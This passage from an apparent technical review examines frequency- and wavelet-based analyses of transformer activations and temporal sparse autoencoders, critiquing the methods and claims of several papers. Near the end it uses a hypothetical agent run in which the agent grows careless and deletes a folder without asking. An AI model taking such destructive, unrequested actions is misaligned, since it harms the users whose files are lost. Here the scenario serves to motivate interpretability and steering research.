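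Discarding information can help a probe identify the topic of a newsgroup post because the correct answer is the same at every token. Without a filter, the probe at a word like "the" has only BERT's activations at that word. After the LOW filter, it has the average of the activations over the whole post, plus one gentle slope from beginning to end. Averaging removes much of what differs between tokens and leaves what they share, for the same reason that it reveals a weak but lasting shift in a noisy signal. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that three of the four whole-text tasks rely on information that stays consistent across the sequence. That would explain why simple averages of activations can work well on them. The fourth task, judging answers to questions, also drew on somewhat higher frequencies.

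The learned filters for sentiment and product category were almost identical, although the two tasks require quite different information. In both tasks, the label stays the same throughout a text. A learned filter may therefore reflect the timescale of the label more than the organization of the model, which weakens the interpretation that BERT keeps topic in a separate slow channel. Filtering the activations of an untrained network would help distinguish these two explanations, since an average over its tokens would still reflect which words a post contains.

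### Training a model with the filters in place

Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT. Their prism layer, placed after BERT's last layer, divides the 768 neurons into five groups and keeps only one frequency band in each. They continued training the model on Wikipedia text for 50,000 steps, using BERT's usual task of filling in masked words, and gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training for comparison. Probes on the prism model reached 51.0% on topic against 32.2% for the ordinary model, and 54.0% against 47.1% on dialog acts. They did slightly worse on part of speech, at 94.4% against 95.9%.

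The groups specialized by task. The LOW group alone scored 45.1% on topic but only 16.8% on part of speech, while the HIGH group alone scored 5.3% on topic and 84.1% on part of speech. Putting a prism after every layer gave worse results on all three tasks than putting a single one at the end. The researchers chose the timescales in advance, whereas later methods set each feature's timescale through training.

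Some of the gain on topic must again come from averaging, because a fifth of the numbers at each token are now close to an average over the whole text. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' experiment, the LOW filter alone had raised topic accuracy by 30 points without retraining.

In another test of the prism model, Tamkin and colleagues masked 100 consecutive tokens in the middle of a text, so that no nearby words could help predict the missing ones. The prism model gave the missing words a higher probability than ordinary BERT did. It also became less certain about the visible words next to the gap, while ordinary BERT did not, which suggests that ordinary BERT relies on close neighbors. The prism model evidently uses more distant text, but this finding applies to a model retrained to do so. The probes on unmodified BERT show only that a property can be decoded at some timescale. *Phase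 Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026) notes that interpreting slow components as broad context is a hypothesis, which the existence of the transform does not prove.

### Where a slow change happened

A DCT weight, like a Fourier amplitude, has no position. Inverting the transform gives every token a value again but does not restore the lost precision. Suppose one feature rises from 0 to 1 at token 128 of a 512-token text and another does so at token 384. The LOW band turns both into smooth curves of the same shape, which climb by about 0.9 and are steepest at token 256, where neither feature changed. The curves differ only in height, because the first feature averages 0.75 over the text and the second 0.25. An analyst who already knew that both features rise from 0 to 1 could use each feature's average to work out where it changed, but could not tell this from the shape of the curve.

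Higher-frequency bands locate events more precisely. The MID band spans about 0.024 cycles per token, so it spreads a one-token event over roughly 40 tokens. The filter's abrupt cutoff also produces fainter ripples beyond those tokens. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such cutoffs cause artifacts, and leave gentler filters and wavelets for future work.

The filter also moves information between tokens, so the filtered value at token 100 depends on the activations at tokens 101 to 512. This matters less for BERT, whose attention has already mixed information from both directions. In a decoder, which processes text from left to right, the filtered activation would contain information that was unavailable to the model at that point, so it cannot show what the model had represented by token 100. *FourierQK* gives the same reason why a plain Fourier reconstruction along positions cannot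 be used inside a left-to-right model.

### Decoder models

More recent work has applied frequency analysis to decoders, mostly for purposes other than explaining long contexts. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) borrowed a technique from brain research. They recorded single neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, GLM-4 and two generations each of Gemma and Llama while the models read a string of four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases. The activation spectrum of a neuron that follows sentences should have a peak at a period of four words, and that of a neuron that follows phrases should have one at two words. All six models had both kinds of neuron. Together, the two kinds made up at most 27% of the neurons in any layer of Gemma and at most 4.5% in any layer of Llama 3.1.

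As a control, the researchers shuffled the words and counted only neurons that responded more strongly to the original order. But shuffling destroys the regular sequence of word types along with the syntax. In a series of sentences like "old friends drink tea", every second word is a noun, so a neuron that only responds to nouns would be counted as a phrase neuron. The method also requires the experimenter to build a rhythm into the text. It detects periods of two and four words, which are much shorter than the slowest timescales in a long context.

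In an experiment closer to the original one, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (*The Hidden States Cookbook*, 2026) fine-tuned the small decoder Llama-3.2-1B to recognize what a customer wants. In half of their variants, they kept only the slowest 40% of frequencies in its last-layer activations before combining the tokens into one vector. This filtering gave no consistent gain, although the BERT results might lead one to expect one because intent, like topic, is a property of the whole query. With a learned weighted average over tokens, filtering lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on plain banking queries from 90.7 to 84.5 and barely changed it, from 90.3 to 90.2, on queries padded with greetings and small talk.

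These classifiers already combined the tokens before deciding, so a slow filter could add little. That fits the view that averaging produced much of the benefit in BERT. Bogachov and colleagues attribute the losses to discarded fast content, but this is hard to reconcile with their results for plain averaging. Removing fast waves does not change a signal's average over all positions, yet the score on the same queries fell from 88.7 to 82.2. Padding short queries to a common length, or some accident of training, seems a more likely cause.

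Only *FreqKV* (Kai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how losing part of the spectrum affects a decoder's output. To save memory, it applies the DCT along the text to the keys and values in the KV cache of briefly fine-tuned Llama models, drops the fast half of the waves and stores the rest as half as many vectors. In Llama 2, the energy of keys and values shifts toward slow waves from layer to layer. The model scored 25.5 on summaries of government reports with the slow half kept, and 14.2 with the fast half. On books, at a length of 16,384 tokens, perplexity (which is lower when the model predicts the next token better) was 7.73 with the slow half and 8.70 with the fast half.

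So the model uses what the slow half contains. But this is a broad definition of slow. It includes every period above four tokens, and the cutoff falls inside the band that Tamkin and colleagues labeled "word". The slow half also holds the average and most of the energy, so removing it changes the signal more than removing the fast half does. A fairer comparison would remove equal energy from each half.

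Kai and colleagues offer further evidence that slow waves carry global meaning. When they replaced 1% of the words in news articles with synonyms, the slow half of the keys and values changed less than the fast half. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic. A change at one token adds a term of the same size to every frequency, as *TARS* (2025) observes when using a Fourier penalty to train models on images and text. Because the slow half has more energy, the same disturbance is a smaller fraction of it.

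Stronger compression isolates timescales closer to those of interest. When Kai and colleagues kept only the slowest 1% of the waves, those with periods above about 200 tokens, Llama 2's score on summarizing government reports fell from 25.5 to 16.0, while its score on questions that combine facts from several documents rose from 34.5 to 35.9. If slow waves held the global content, summarization should have suffered less than question answering. However, up to about 4,000 of the newest tokens stay uncompressed, and these may have contained many of the answers. Llama 3's score on the same reports fell only slightly, from 30.0 to 29.1.

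Compression makes the model less accurate at finding a planted fact. With half the frequency components kept, Llama 3 scored 97.4 on this task in 8,000-token texts, which roughly fill its cache, and 25.5 in 16,000-token texts, where compression has begun. Its score for picking out frequent words held steady, at 84.7 and 87.3, but its score on a second word-counting task fell from 91.8 to 45.1. The results therefore only partly fit the expectation that compression loses local detail but keeps global content.

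He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FourierSampler*, studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a passage in any order. They split the last layer's activations into slow and fast halves at the middle of the frequency spectrum, again a period of four tokens. Conjunctions and prepositions tended toward the slow half and nouns toward the fast half, which they interpret as structure versus detail. Filling in tokens with a larger slow share first raised one model's average score on five mathematics and programming tests from 46.9 to 50.9. However, a conjunction lasts only one token, so a large slow share means that its activation resembles the local average, not that it represents anything lasting.

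Two other works use similar methods or terms but do not test slow content. *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models* (2024) trains filters along the tokens inside decoder layers to improve pre-training. In *LLM Hallucination Detection*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) write of "temporal signals" but sample them across layers, so their frequencies describe change over depth rather than along the text.

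None of these studies repeats the band-by-band probing on a decoder with a long context. The BERT experiments used windows of 512 tokens, about half a percent of the invented run, and any variation slower than their slowest wave ended up in the average or in a single slope. Kai and colleagues tested up to 256,000 tokens. Their compressed model's perplexity on books stayed at 7.73 from 32,000 tokens onward, so the additional 224,000 tokens neither worsened nor improved its predictions.

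## Wavelets applied to transformers

A cosine weight measures only how strongly a feature varies at a given speed, while a wavelet coefficient also measures where in the text it varies, within the Gabor bound. Researchers have applied wavelets to several quantities in transformers, though rarely to activations along a text. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti and colleagues follow one token through the layers. Ruscio and colleagues decompose attention weights, which show which tokens a head attends to but not what information it takes from them. Zeris (2026), in *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields*, analyzes attention weights by how far back each token attends. Two works transform a trained model's activations along the text. *Energy-Gated Attention* (2026), also by Zeris, includes one figure showing the result for a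 line from *Hamlet*. *STaMP* (2025), by Federici, Del Chiaro and colleagues, uses the transform to compress activations rather than explain them.

| Work | What it decomposes | Axis | Length of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarti and colleagues | Activation of one token | Depth | 12–36 layers |
| Li and colleagues (Fourier, not wavelets) | Activation of one token | Depth | 28–32 layers, four samples each |
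| Ruscio and colleagues | Attention weights | Token position | Wikipedia passages |
| Zeris | Attention weights | Distance back from a token | 256 characters |
| *Energy-Gated Attention* | Activations | Token position | 64 characters |
| Federici and colleagues | Activations | Token position | 2,048 tokens |

### One token's path through the layers

Chakrabarti and colleagues compared sentences such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". The word "crushed" enters the model as nearly the same vector in both, and its activations then diverge as the layers bring in the context. The researchers recorded the activation $\mathbf{x}_l$ after each of the $L$ layers, and the update $\Delta_l$ that each layer adds. To get one number per layer, they projected everything onto a single direction, computed from all pairs $k$ of metaphorical and literal sentences:

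$$\mathbf{v}^* \propto \sum_k \sum_{l} \left(\Delta_l^{\text{met},k} - \Delta_l^{\text{lit},k}\right)$$

A token's updates add up to its last activation minus its first, so the intermediate activations cancel. Since the first activations are nearly equal, $\mathbf{v}^*$ is roughly the direction in which metaphorical and literal uses differ, on average, at the last layer. The signal $s(l) = \mathbf{v}^* \cdot \mathbf{x}_l$ then measures how far the word's activation at layer $l$ has moved toward the last-layer activation of a typical metaphorical use.

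They joined the values of $s$ with straight lines, extended the first and last values as constants beyond the ends, and applied a Morlet wavelet, which is a wave under a bell curve:

$$W(a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a}}\int s(t)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{t-b}{a}\right)dt, \qquad \psi(t) = e^{-t^2/2}\cos 5t$$

The squares of these coefficients form a scalogram, a map of how much the signal varies at each scale $a$ near each layer $b$. The researchers used every whole-number scale from 1 to $L+1$. At each layer they divided the squares by their total, which gives proportions $p_1, \dots, p_{L+1}$, and computed the conditional scale entropy:

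$$H(b) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

If all the energy near layer $b$ is at one scale, $H$ is zero. If it is spread evenly over $n$ scales, $H$ is $\ln n$.

Doubling every update doubles every coefficient and leaves the proportions unchanged, so the entropy does not depend on the overall size of the updates. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that a difference in entropy cannot come from the size of the update at any individual layer. Their theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers only the case where all updates grow by the same factor. If a metaphor tripled the update at layer 7 and left the others alone, the proportions would change, and the entropy usually would too.

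The first experiment used 25 constructed sentence pairs and five models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to GPT-oss (20 billion). In every model, metaphors had higher entropy than literal uses over a continuous range of layers. To test whether such a range could arise by chance, the researchers repeatedly flipped the sign of the entropy difference for randomly chosen pairs and recorded the strongest cluster of neighboring layers each time. The last column of the table comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

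| Model | Layers | Range with higher entropy | p-value | Scales free of edge effects, mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2–8 | <0.001 | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 5–13 | 0.007 | 6 of 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0–12 | <0.001 | 4 of 37 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 5–11 | <0.001 | 5 of 33 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 24 | 0–13 | <0.001 | 4 of 25 |

The differences are small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1, and metaphors raise it by an average of 0.017 in layers 5 to 13, equivalent to spreading the energy over 1.7% more scales. At the layer with the strongest evidence, 18 of the 25 pairs differed in the expected direction. Other measures were less stable. Total wavelet energy differed between metaphors and literal uses in GPT-2 Medium but not in the two largest models, and a measure of how evenly the updates were distributed changed sign when the researchers increased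 the number of pairs from 10 to 25.

They then ran GPT-2 Medium on 200 pairs from a corpus of annotated English, in which most metaphors are conventional. Relative to the variation between pairs, the effect was about half as large (0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.34). With $\mathbf{v}^*$ from the constructed sentences, entropy was higher in layers 0 to 4, entirely outside the original range. With a direction computed from the 200 pairs, it was higher in layers 5 to 10. The two directions are only about 15 degrees apart, yet the effect appeared in different layers. Chakrabarti and colleagues nevertheless present the second result as independent confirmation of the original range.

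Computing the direction from the sentences under test is also somewhat circular, because even accidental differences between the two groups would push their endpoints apart along $\mathbf{v}^*$. The significance test does not account for this, since it flips the entropy differences without recomputing the direction. In GPT-2 Medium, a direction computed from any 24 of the constructed pairs correctly separated the remaining pair, which supports the direction but does not test the entropy.

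To control for difficulty, the researchers compared simple and complex literal sentences, such as ones about a knife cutting bread and a surgeon cutting through layers of tissue. They found no significant difference at any layer. But with only 10 pairs, a test at one layer would detect an effect as large as the original about a quarter of the time. The control also reused the direction for metaphors. A fair comparison would compute a new direction for simple and complex sentences.

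Another control compared two metaphors, "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is a speeding bullet", with the literal sentence "She is very fast". In 10 such sets, both metaphors had higher entropy than the literal sentence and did not differ from each other. This makes it less likely that sentence meaning explains the effect. In this example, though, both metaphors end in a noun and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, so part of speech could explain the effect.

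### Few octaves and long edges

A multiscale analysis across the layers of a 12-layer model covers only a narrow range of periods. With one value per layer, the shortest period it can resolve is two layers and the longest that fits in the record is 12, a range of 2.6 octaves. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the range is 15.6 octaves. The Morlet wavelet at scale $a$ has a period of about $1.26a$ layers, so at scale 1 it oscillates faster than one value per layer can resolve, and it responds to the corners where the straight lines interpolated between layers meet.

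At large scales, the wavelet extends past the ends of the model. By a common rule for this wavelet, edge effects are strong wherever the nearest end is closer than $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, six layers from either end, only scales 1 to 4 avoid strong edge effects. The last column of the table above shows the same rule applied to the middle of each range that had higher entropy. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-oss, the range begins at the input, where edge effects reach every scale. Padding with constants avoids a false jump at the ends, but many coefficients still depend partly on the padding.

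Using whole-number scales also gives slow changes extra weight. Of the 25 scales used for GPT-2 Medium, 13 lie in the slowest octave, and neighboring scales respond to nearly the same changes. A single gradual increase across the layers can therefore spread its energy over many scales and produce a high entropy. Repeating the analysis with scales spaced evenly by octave, and only those that fit inside the model, would be worthwhile. The results suggest that metaphors change the shape of a word's path through the layers, but they are weaker evidence that the model coordinates processing across many scales.

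Li and colleagues also treat depth as time, in a method for detecting hallucinations (answers that are false or unsupported). They take the last token of an answer and record four vectors in each layer: the attention output, the residual stream after adding it, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after adding that. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 128 samples in each of 4,096 dimensions. They then apply a Fourier transform to each dimension and keep only the strongest non-constant component, so a classifier receives 4,096 numbers.

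On four sets of questions, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.87 for Llama, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for HaloScope, an earlier detector that also uses internal states. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the advantage ranged from 0.01 on TruthfulQA to 0.23 on NQ Open. However, the spectrum is hard to interpret. Two of the four vectors in each layer are running sums and the other two are single contributions, so the spectrum would have strong peaks at periods of four and two samples even if nothing changed between layers. The strongest component may reflect this sampling pattern. Unlike a scalogram, the spectrum also cannot show at which layer an answer went wrong.

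### Rotary encoding and its uncertainty principle

Attention compares queries with keys, and the comparison contains no information about word order unless the designers add it. Most current open models do so with rotary position encoding. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow for pair $i$ at token $m$ by an angle $m\theta_i$. The contribution of that pair to the match between a query at token $t$ and a key at token $j$ is then

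$$r_i \cos\!\big(\theta_i\,(t-j) + \varphi_i\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the product of the arrows' lengths and $\varphi_i$ depends on the angle between them before turning. Only the distance $t-j$ matters, not the absolute positions. In the original version $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$, so in a head with keys of length 128 the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

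Ruscio and colleagues argue that this encoding has an inherent trade-off. A fast rotation separates neighboring tokens clearly but soon repeats, so distant tokens look alike, while a slow one covers long distances but hardly distinguishes neighbors. They compare this to the uncertainty principle and propose that attention heads compensate by learning to behave like wavelets, some at short range and some at long range. The trade-off applies to a single pair, but a head of this size has 64 pairs, and they complement one another like the hands of a clock, where the hour hand shows which turn the minute hand is on, so the encoding provides a wide range of scales before any training.

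Their main data are the attention patterns of seven models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Pythia with 12 billion, on 500 Wikipedia passages. A pattern is the list of weights an attention head assigns to the tokens of a passage. Between 60% and 80% of the spectral power was in the lowest quarter of the frequency range. They associate this band with topic and document structure, but it includes every period above eight tokens.

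Ruscio and colleagues also decomposed the patterns with a short wavelet, Daubechies-2, and found that the inverse transform reproduces them with an error of about one part in ten million. This transform can rebuild any list of numbers, just as the Haar averages and differences rebuilt 9, 7, 3, 5. The small error therefore shows only that the software works, though Ruscio and colleagues take it as a sign that the heads form a coherent wavelet-like system.

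Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to obey the uncertainty principle, based on how two entropies correlate across attention heads. Positional entropy is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens, and spectral entropy is high when the attention pattern contains many frequencies. The correlation was negative in every model, from −0.42 in Mistral 7B to −0.74 in Pythia 2.8B.

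The trade-off between positional and spectral entropy is mathematical, so models don't have to learn it and can't avoid it. A head that attends to only one of eight tokens has zero positional entropy, and its flat spectrum has the maximum entropy, $\ln 8 = 2.08$. A head that attends equally to all eight has a positional entropy of 2.08 and zero spectral entropy, because all its power is in the constant component. Any collection of narrow and broad patterns will tend to show the same negative correlation, whether or not it comes from a trained model. The paper uses the uncertainty principle as an analogy. It doesn't derive a lower bound for its two entropies or measure how close a head comes to one. A weaker correlation, as in Mistral, therefore doesn't show that a model handles the trade-off more efficiently.

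Scale sensitivity is a more informative measure. The researchers shortened each passage to half its tokens, recomputed the wavelet coefficients and measured how much they changed, where zero means no change. Llama 3.2 3B, which uses rotary encoding, scored 0.04, GPT-2 0.14, BERT 0.51 and T5 0.63. The researchers attribute the difference to rotary encoding, but the models also differ in size, training data and architecture. The comparison lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although the standard version learns a vector for each position. Many decoders also put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. A head that does this would hardly change when the passage is shortened, so it would seem scale-invariant without processing several scales.

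The training history of Pythia 6.9B is the most direct test of whether wavelet-like behavior emerges, and it partly contradicts the claim. The share of power in the slow band fell from 77% before training to 60% after. Sensitivity to halving the text rose from 0.52 to 0.74, so the patterns became less scale-invariant, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a Pythia model of the same size scores 0.06 on the same measure, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Some heads do attend to nearby tokens and others to distant ones, but the evidence that they form a wavelet system is weak.

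Zeris's *Beyond Sinusoids* uses the uncertainty principle as a design criterion. Each pair of numbers in its position encoding is a wave multiplied by a bell curve, $e^{i\omega b}\,e^{-b^2/2\sigma^2}$ at position $b$, and training adjusts both the frequency $\omega$ and the width $\sigma$. As the width grows without limit, the bell curve flattens, leaving the constant rotation of rotary encoding. The encoding reaches the Gabor bound because the bell curve is Gaussian by design, so reaching the bound doesn't show what models learn.

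The bell curve is centered on the start of the text, and the learned widths were between 1.5 and 4.5 characters. By character 20, even the widest curve has fallen to 0.005% of its peak height, so the encoding contains almost no information about later positions. In a small model of Shakespeare's text, the encoding gave a validation loss of 1.506 when used alone, against 1.464 for rotary encoding. It did better when combined with another mechanism, but Zeris ran each test only once, on inputs of 256 characters.

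### How far back a token looks

In *Multiscale POD*, Zeris applies a Morlet wavelet to the attention weights of similar small models, along the distance from the current token. Most of the energy was at scales up to 7 characters in the first two of six layers, and at 20 or more in the last two. This agrees with the common finding that early layers process local patterns and later ones broader context, although even 30 characters is only about six words.

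The distance over which a model attends also differs from how long its states last. In the invented run, the model might attend to the instruction, 99,500 tokens back, for only one token. A state could persist for thousands of tokens through short-range attention alone, if each token copied it from the one before. A scalogram over distance therefore cannot show whether a model has slow states.

To extract the patterns at each scale, Zeris multiplies the attention weights by a bell curve centered on distance zero, then looks for the components that vary most between texts. The curve for scale 31 therefore includes all the distances covered by the curve for scale 3, so the "coarse" patterns may consist largely of short-range attention.

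### Wavelets as part of the model

Other researchers build wavelets into the architecture. *Wavelet GPT* (2024) adds averages over windows of several lengths between a decoder's layers and trains the model with them. *WNet* (2026) replaces attention with wavelet filters to pass information between tokens. The design of such a model determines its timescales. For example, three levels of Haar filters combine 8 tokens, while three levels of the longer db10 filter, which covers 20 values at a time, combine 134.

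If a probe found a slow state in one of these models, it might only have found the averages that the designers built in. Better predictions from these models would show that slow information is useful when the model has easy access to it. Neither result would show whether an ordinary transformer computes such averages, just as adding the prism layer to BERT did not show what BERT does without it. An ablation on an unmodified model would be a more direct test. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by Abraham and colleagues that removed wavelet components from the attention maps of vision transformers, but those maps cover positions in an image rather than in a text.

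### Activations along the text

The picture in *Energy-Gated Attention* shows the third layer of a small trained model as it reads 64 characters of "To be or not to be". Bright vertical bands spanning all scales appear at words such as "be", "question" and "suffer", which the paper describes as content words that the model learns to amplify. Any sudden change produces large coefficients at every scale, so the bands indicate that activations change sharply at those words, but not why. The picture also averages the coefficients over all 256 dimensions, which would obscure a slowly changing state held in only one of them.

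Federici and colleagues wanted to store the activations of current models, including Llama 3 8B, in 4 bits per number instead of 16, which normally damages the output. They applied a Haar transform along the tokens before rounding, kept 64 coefficients at 8 bits, and inverted the transform afterward. On Wikipedia text of 2,048 tokens, this reduced the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 668 to 95 with plain rounding, and from 6.89 to 6.77 when combined with the best existing method. Without any rounding, the perplexity was 6.14.

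The method works because neighboring tokens have similar activations, so a few slow coefficients contain much of the energy. In a complete Haar transform of 2,048 tokens, the first 64 coefficients describe the averages over blocks of 32 tokens. The method's success is good evidence that the activations of ordinary decoders have a large slow component along the text. But this component may be partly an offset that all activations share, or it may follow the vocabulary of the passage. Either would make the activations easier to compress, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model maintains a slow state.

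*WaveFilter* (2026) applies wavelets to the stored keys of long inputs to select which tokens a diffusion language model should use. It describes the slowest coefficients as capturing global meaning, but its purpose is retrieval. Other papers apply wavelets along the text to detect AI-written prose. *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary* (2025) applies a Morlet wavelet to a statistic of the text, and *DWT-Fusion* (2026) decomposes the probability that a model assigns to each token. *DWT-Fusion* uses at most three levels, so with Haar filters its slowest comparison covers eight tokens.

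Chakrabarti and colleagues write that nobody had yet used wavelets to analyze the "hidden-state trajectories" of trained language models. Seven months earlier, however, Federici and colleagues had applied wavelets to the sequence of activations along a text in trained models, so the claim seems right only if a trajectory means a token's path through the layers. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use wavelets to explain activations along token position in long inputs or agent runs.

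### What a study of long runs would need

A wavelet analysis of the invented run would probably miss the slide into batch work if it used a scalogram of all dimensions together, so the study would need a direction chosen in advance. Researchers could train a probe on other runs to distinguish careful steps from careless ones, fix its direction, and project the invented run onto it. They should also report the results for several plausible directions, given how far the metaphor effect moved when the direction turned by 15 degrees.

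The slide lasts 35,000 tokens. A Haar wavelet of similar length, 32,768 tokens, fits into the run only three times without overlap, so one run gives three separate measurements at that scale. Overlapping wavelets would locate the change better but add little independent evidence. A study would therefore need many runs, ideally with slides that start at different places.

A wavelet analysis of an agent's run would also need a control with shuffled text. Shuffling individual tokens would produce nonsense, so the control should shuffle whole agent steps and run the model again on the new order. If the slow component at each step stays the same wherever the step ends up, it reflects the words of that step, such as commands that act on whole folders, and the slow curve in the original run merely follows the text. If the component changes with the order, it depends on what came before. Some shuffled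 runs will be incoherent because a step may refer to a file that the agent has not yet opened, so the researchers would have to choose steps that can be exchanged.

Finally, the researchers could test whether the slow component affects behavior by removing it along the chosen direction, keeping the faster changes, and checking whether the agent now asks before deleting the folder. Over a few hundred tokens, this amounts to subtracting a constant vector, a common way to steer a model. The wavelet analysis would determine when and for how long to subtract it. As controls, the researchers would remove the same amount of energy at a faster scale, and in another direction at the same scale. The change would have to cover the whole stretch, because the model can otherwise recover the slow component from the keys and values of earlier tokens. In a live run, the researchers would have to estimate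 the slow component from past tokens alone.

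## Sparse features trained to have timescales

Wavelet analysis requires someone to choose a direction to follow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes each activation with a few features from a learned dictionary, supplies thousands of candidate directions without needing labels. But ordinary SAEs process each token on its own, and many of their features respond to single words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) lists dozens of features in one public SAE that activate on the word "the". Such features do little to explain why a model's work gradually becomes careless over 35,000 tokens, so several groups have changed SAE training to make some features stay active for longer.

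### The independence assumption

Lubana and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Write $\mathbf{z}_t$ for the code at token $t$ (the list of its feature values) and $D$ for the dictionary. An SAE minimizes

$$\sum_{t} \Big( \|\mathbf{x}_t - D\mathbf{z}_t\|^2 + \beta R(\mathbf{z}_t) \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation and $R$ penalizes active features. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to finding the most probable codes under the prior

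$$P(\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_T) \;\propto\; \prod_t e^{-\beta R(\mathbf{z}_t)}.$$

Because the prior is a product with one factor per token, features at different tokens are independent under it. An active chemistry feature at token 500 does not raise the prior probability of one at token 501. The factors are also identical, so the expected number of active features under the prior is the same at token 5 as at token 5,000.

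Data can override a prior, though. If the activations at tokens 500 and 501 both point along a chemistry direction, an ordinary SAE will activate the same feature at both tokens. But the objective doesn't reward this repetition, so when two descriptions fit about equally well, it doesn't favor the steadier one.

Ordinary SAE features persist to some extent. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how strongly later activations point along a feature's direction after the feature has been active. In natural documents, the excess over the feature's average fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. In text assembled from sentences of unrelated documents, it fell as about $\tau^{-0.9}$. At these rates, 17% of the excess at a lag of one token remains after 256 tokens in natural documents, compared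 with less than 1% in the assembled text. The persistence therefore depends on the document staying coherent. This could be because the model carries the topic forward or because the text keeps returning to it.

Lubana and colleagues offer two measurements against the independence prior. For the first, they took activations at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length one, and computed

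$$d_t = \frac{1}{\text{average of } (\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}'_t)^2},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ and $\mathbf{x}'_t$ come from two different texts. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. It rose steadily with position in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them, so that a fixed budget of active features eventually becomes too small.

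That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because $d_t$ measures how activations vary across texts. Suppose every activation contains exactly one feature, drawn from 10 possibilities early in a text and from 100 later, once the texts have settled into different topics. Then $d_t$ rises from 10 to 100, although each activation still needs only one feature. The measurement does show that activations don't have the same statistics at every position.

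The second measurement, quoted earlier, is that 500 preceding tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Lubana and colleagues measured how much of the current activation a weighted sum of the earlier ones could reproduce. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would capture 22% of a signal without structure. Activations from an unrelated text would capture more, because all activations tend to vary along some shared directions. The 80% is therefore an upper bound on what the particular context contributes.

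### Predictable and novel parts

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx D\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + D\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$$

An attention step mixes the codes of earlier tokens into the predictable code $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as a sparse novel code $\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$, so the independence assumption now applies only to the remainder. Because the attention step uses the current activation as its query, "predictable" here means that a mixture of earlier codes can approximate that part of the activation, which is a weaker condition than being able to forecast it.

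On stories of at most 100 tokens, the predictable codes matched the slow half of the activations' variation (periods above roughly 20 tokens) with a similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fast half with 0.18. The novel codes scored 0.19 on the slow half and 0.75 on the fast half. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so they capture fast content better but still pick up some slow content.

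Three kinds of text illustrate the difference:

- **Stories.** Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of scene, most under 150 tokens. Predictable codes were much more alike within a scene than across scenes. Ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped repeated words, such as every "and".
- **Garden-path sentences.** In "The old man the boat", readers first take "old man" as a person, until the ending forces "man" to be a verb. In 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat", the similarity between subject and verb in the predictable code hardly changed. In ordinary SAE codes it changed a lot, and clustering those codes gave the misleading reading.
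- **Dialog.** In the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats, only the predictable code cleanly separated user from assistant. On a two-dimensional map, one conversation traced a smooth path with a tortuosity (a measure of twisting) of about 2, against 25 to 30 for the other codes.

The garden-path result is the hardest to interpret. When the model reads "man", it has not yet seen "the boat", so the activation there cannot contain the final reading. Lubana and colleagues argue that the activation should represent both possible readings, which would explain the stable similarity. But a code made by mixing earlier codes will change little when one word changes, whether or not it represents grammar. Mixing could also explain why the codes change smoothly over stories and dialogs. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be smooth too, so it would make a useful control.

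The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by smoothness alone. The researchers placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and had Gemma-2-2B read a 500-token random walk between neighboring words. The predictable codes reproduced the grid's layout. With these codes, replacing the last token's representation with that of another word shifted the model's predictions toward that word's neighbors for four of the nine words, compared with none for the other codes.

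The slow share of an activation depends on how it is measured and on the layer's depth. On web text, the predictable part made up 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. A large component that varies little may be partly an offset common to all tokens, as in the compression results of Federici and colleagues. When Lubana and colleagues trained their method 81% of the way through Llama's layers, the predictable part no longer dominated, which they attribute to late layers discarding context that the next token doesn't need.

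### Features trained to agree between neighbors

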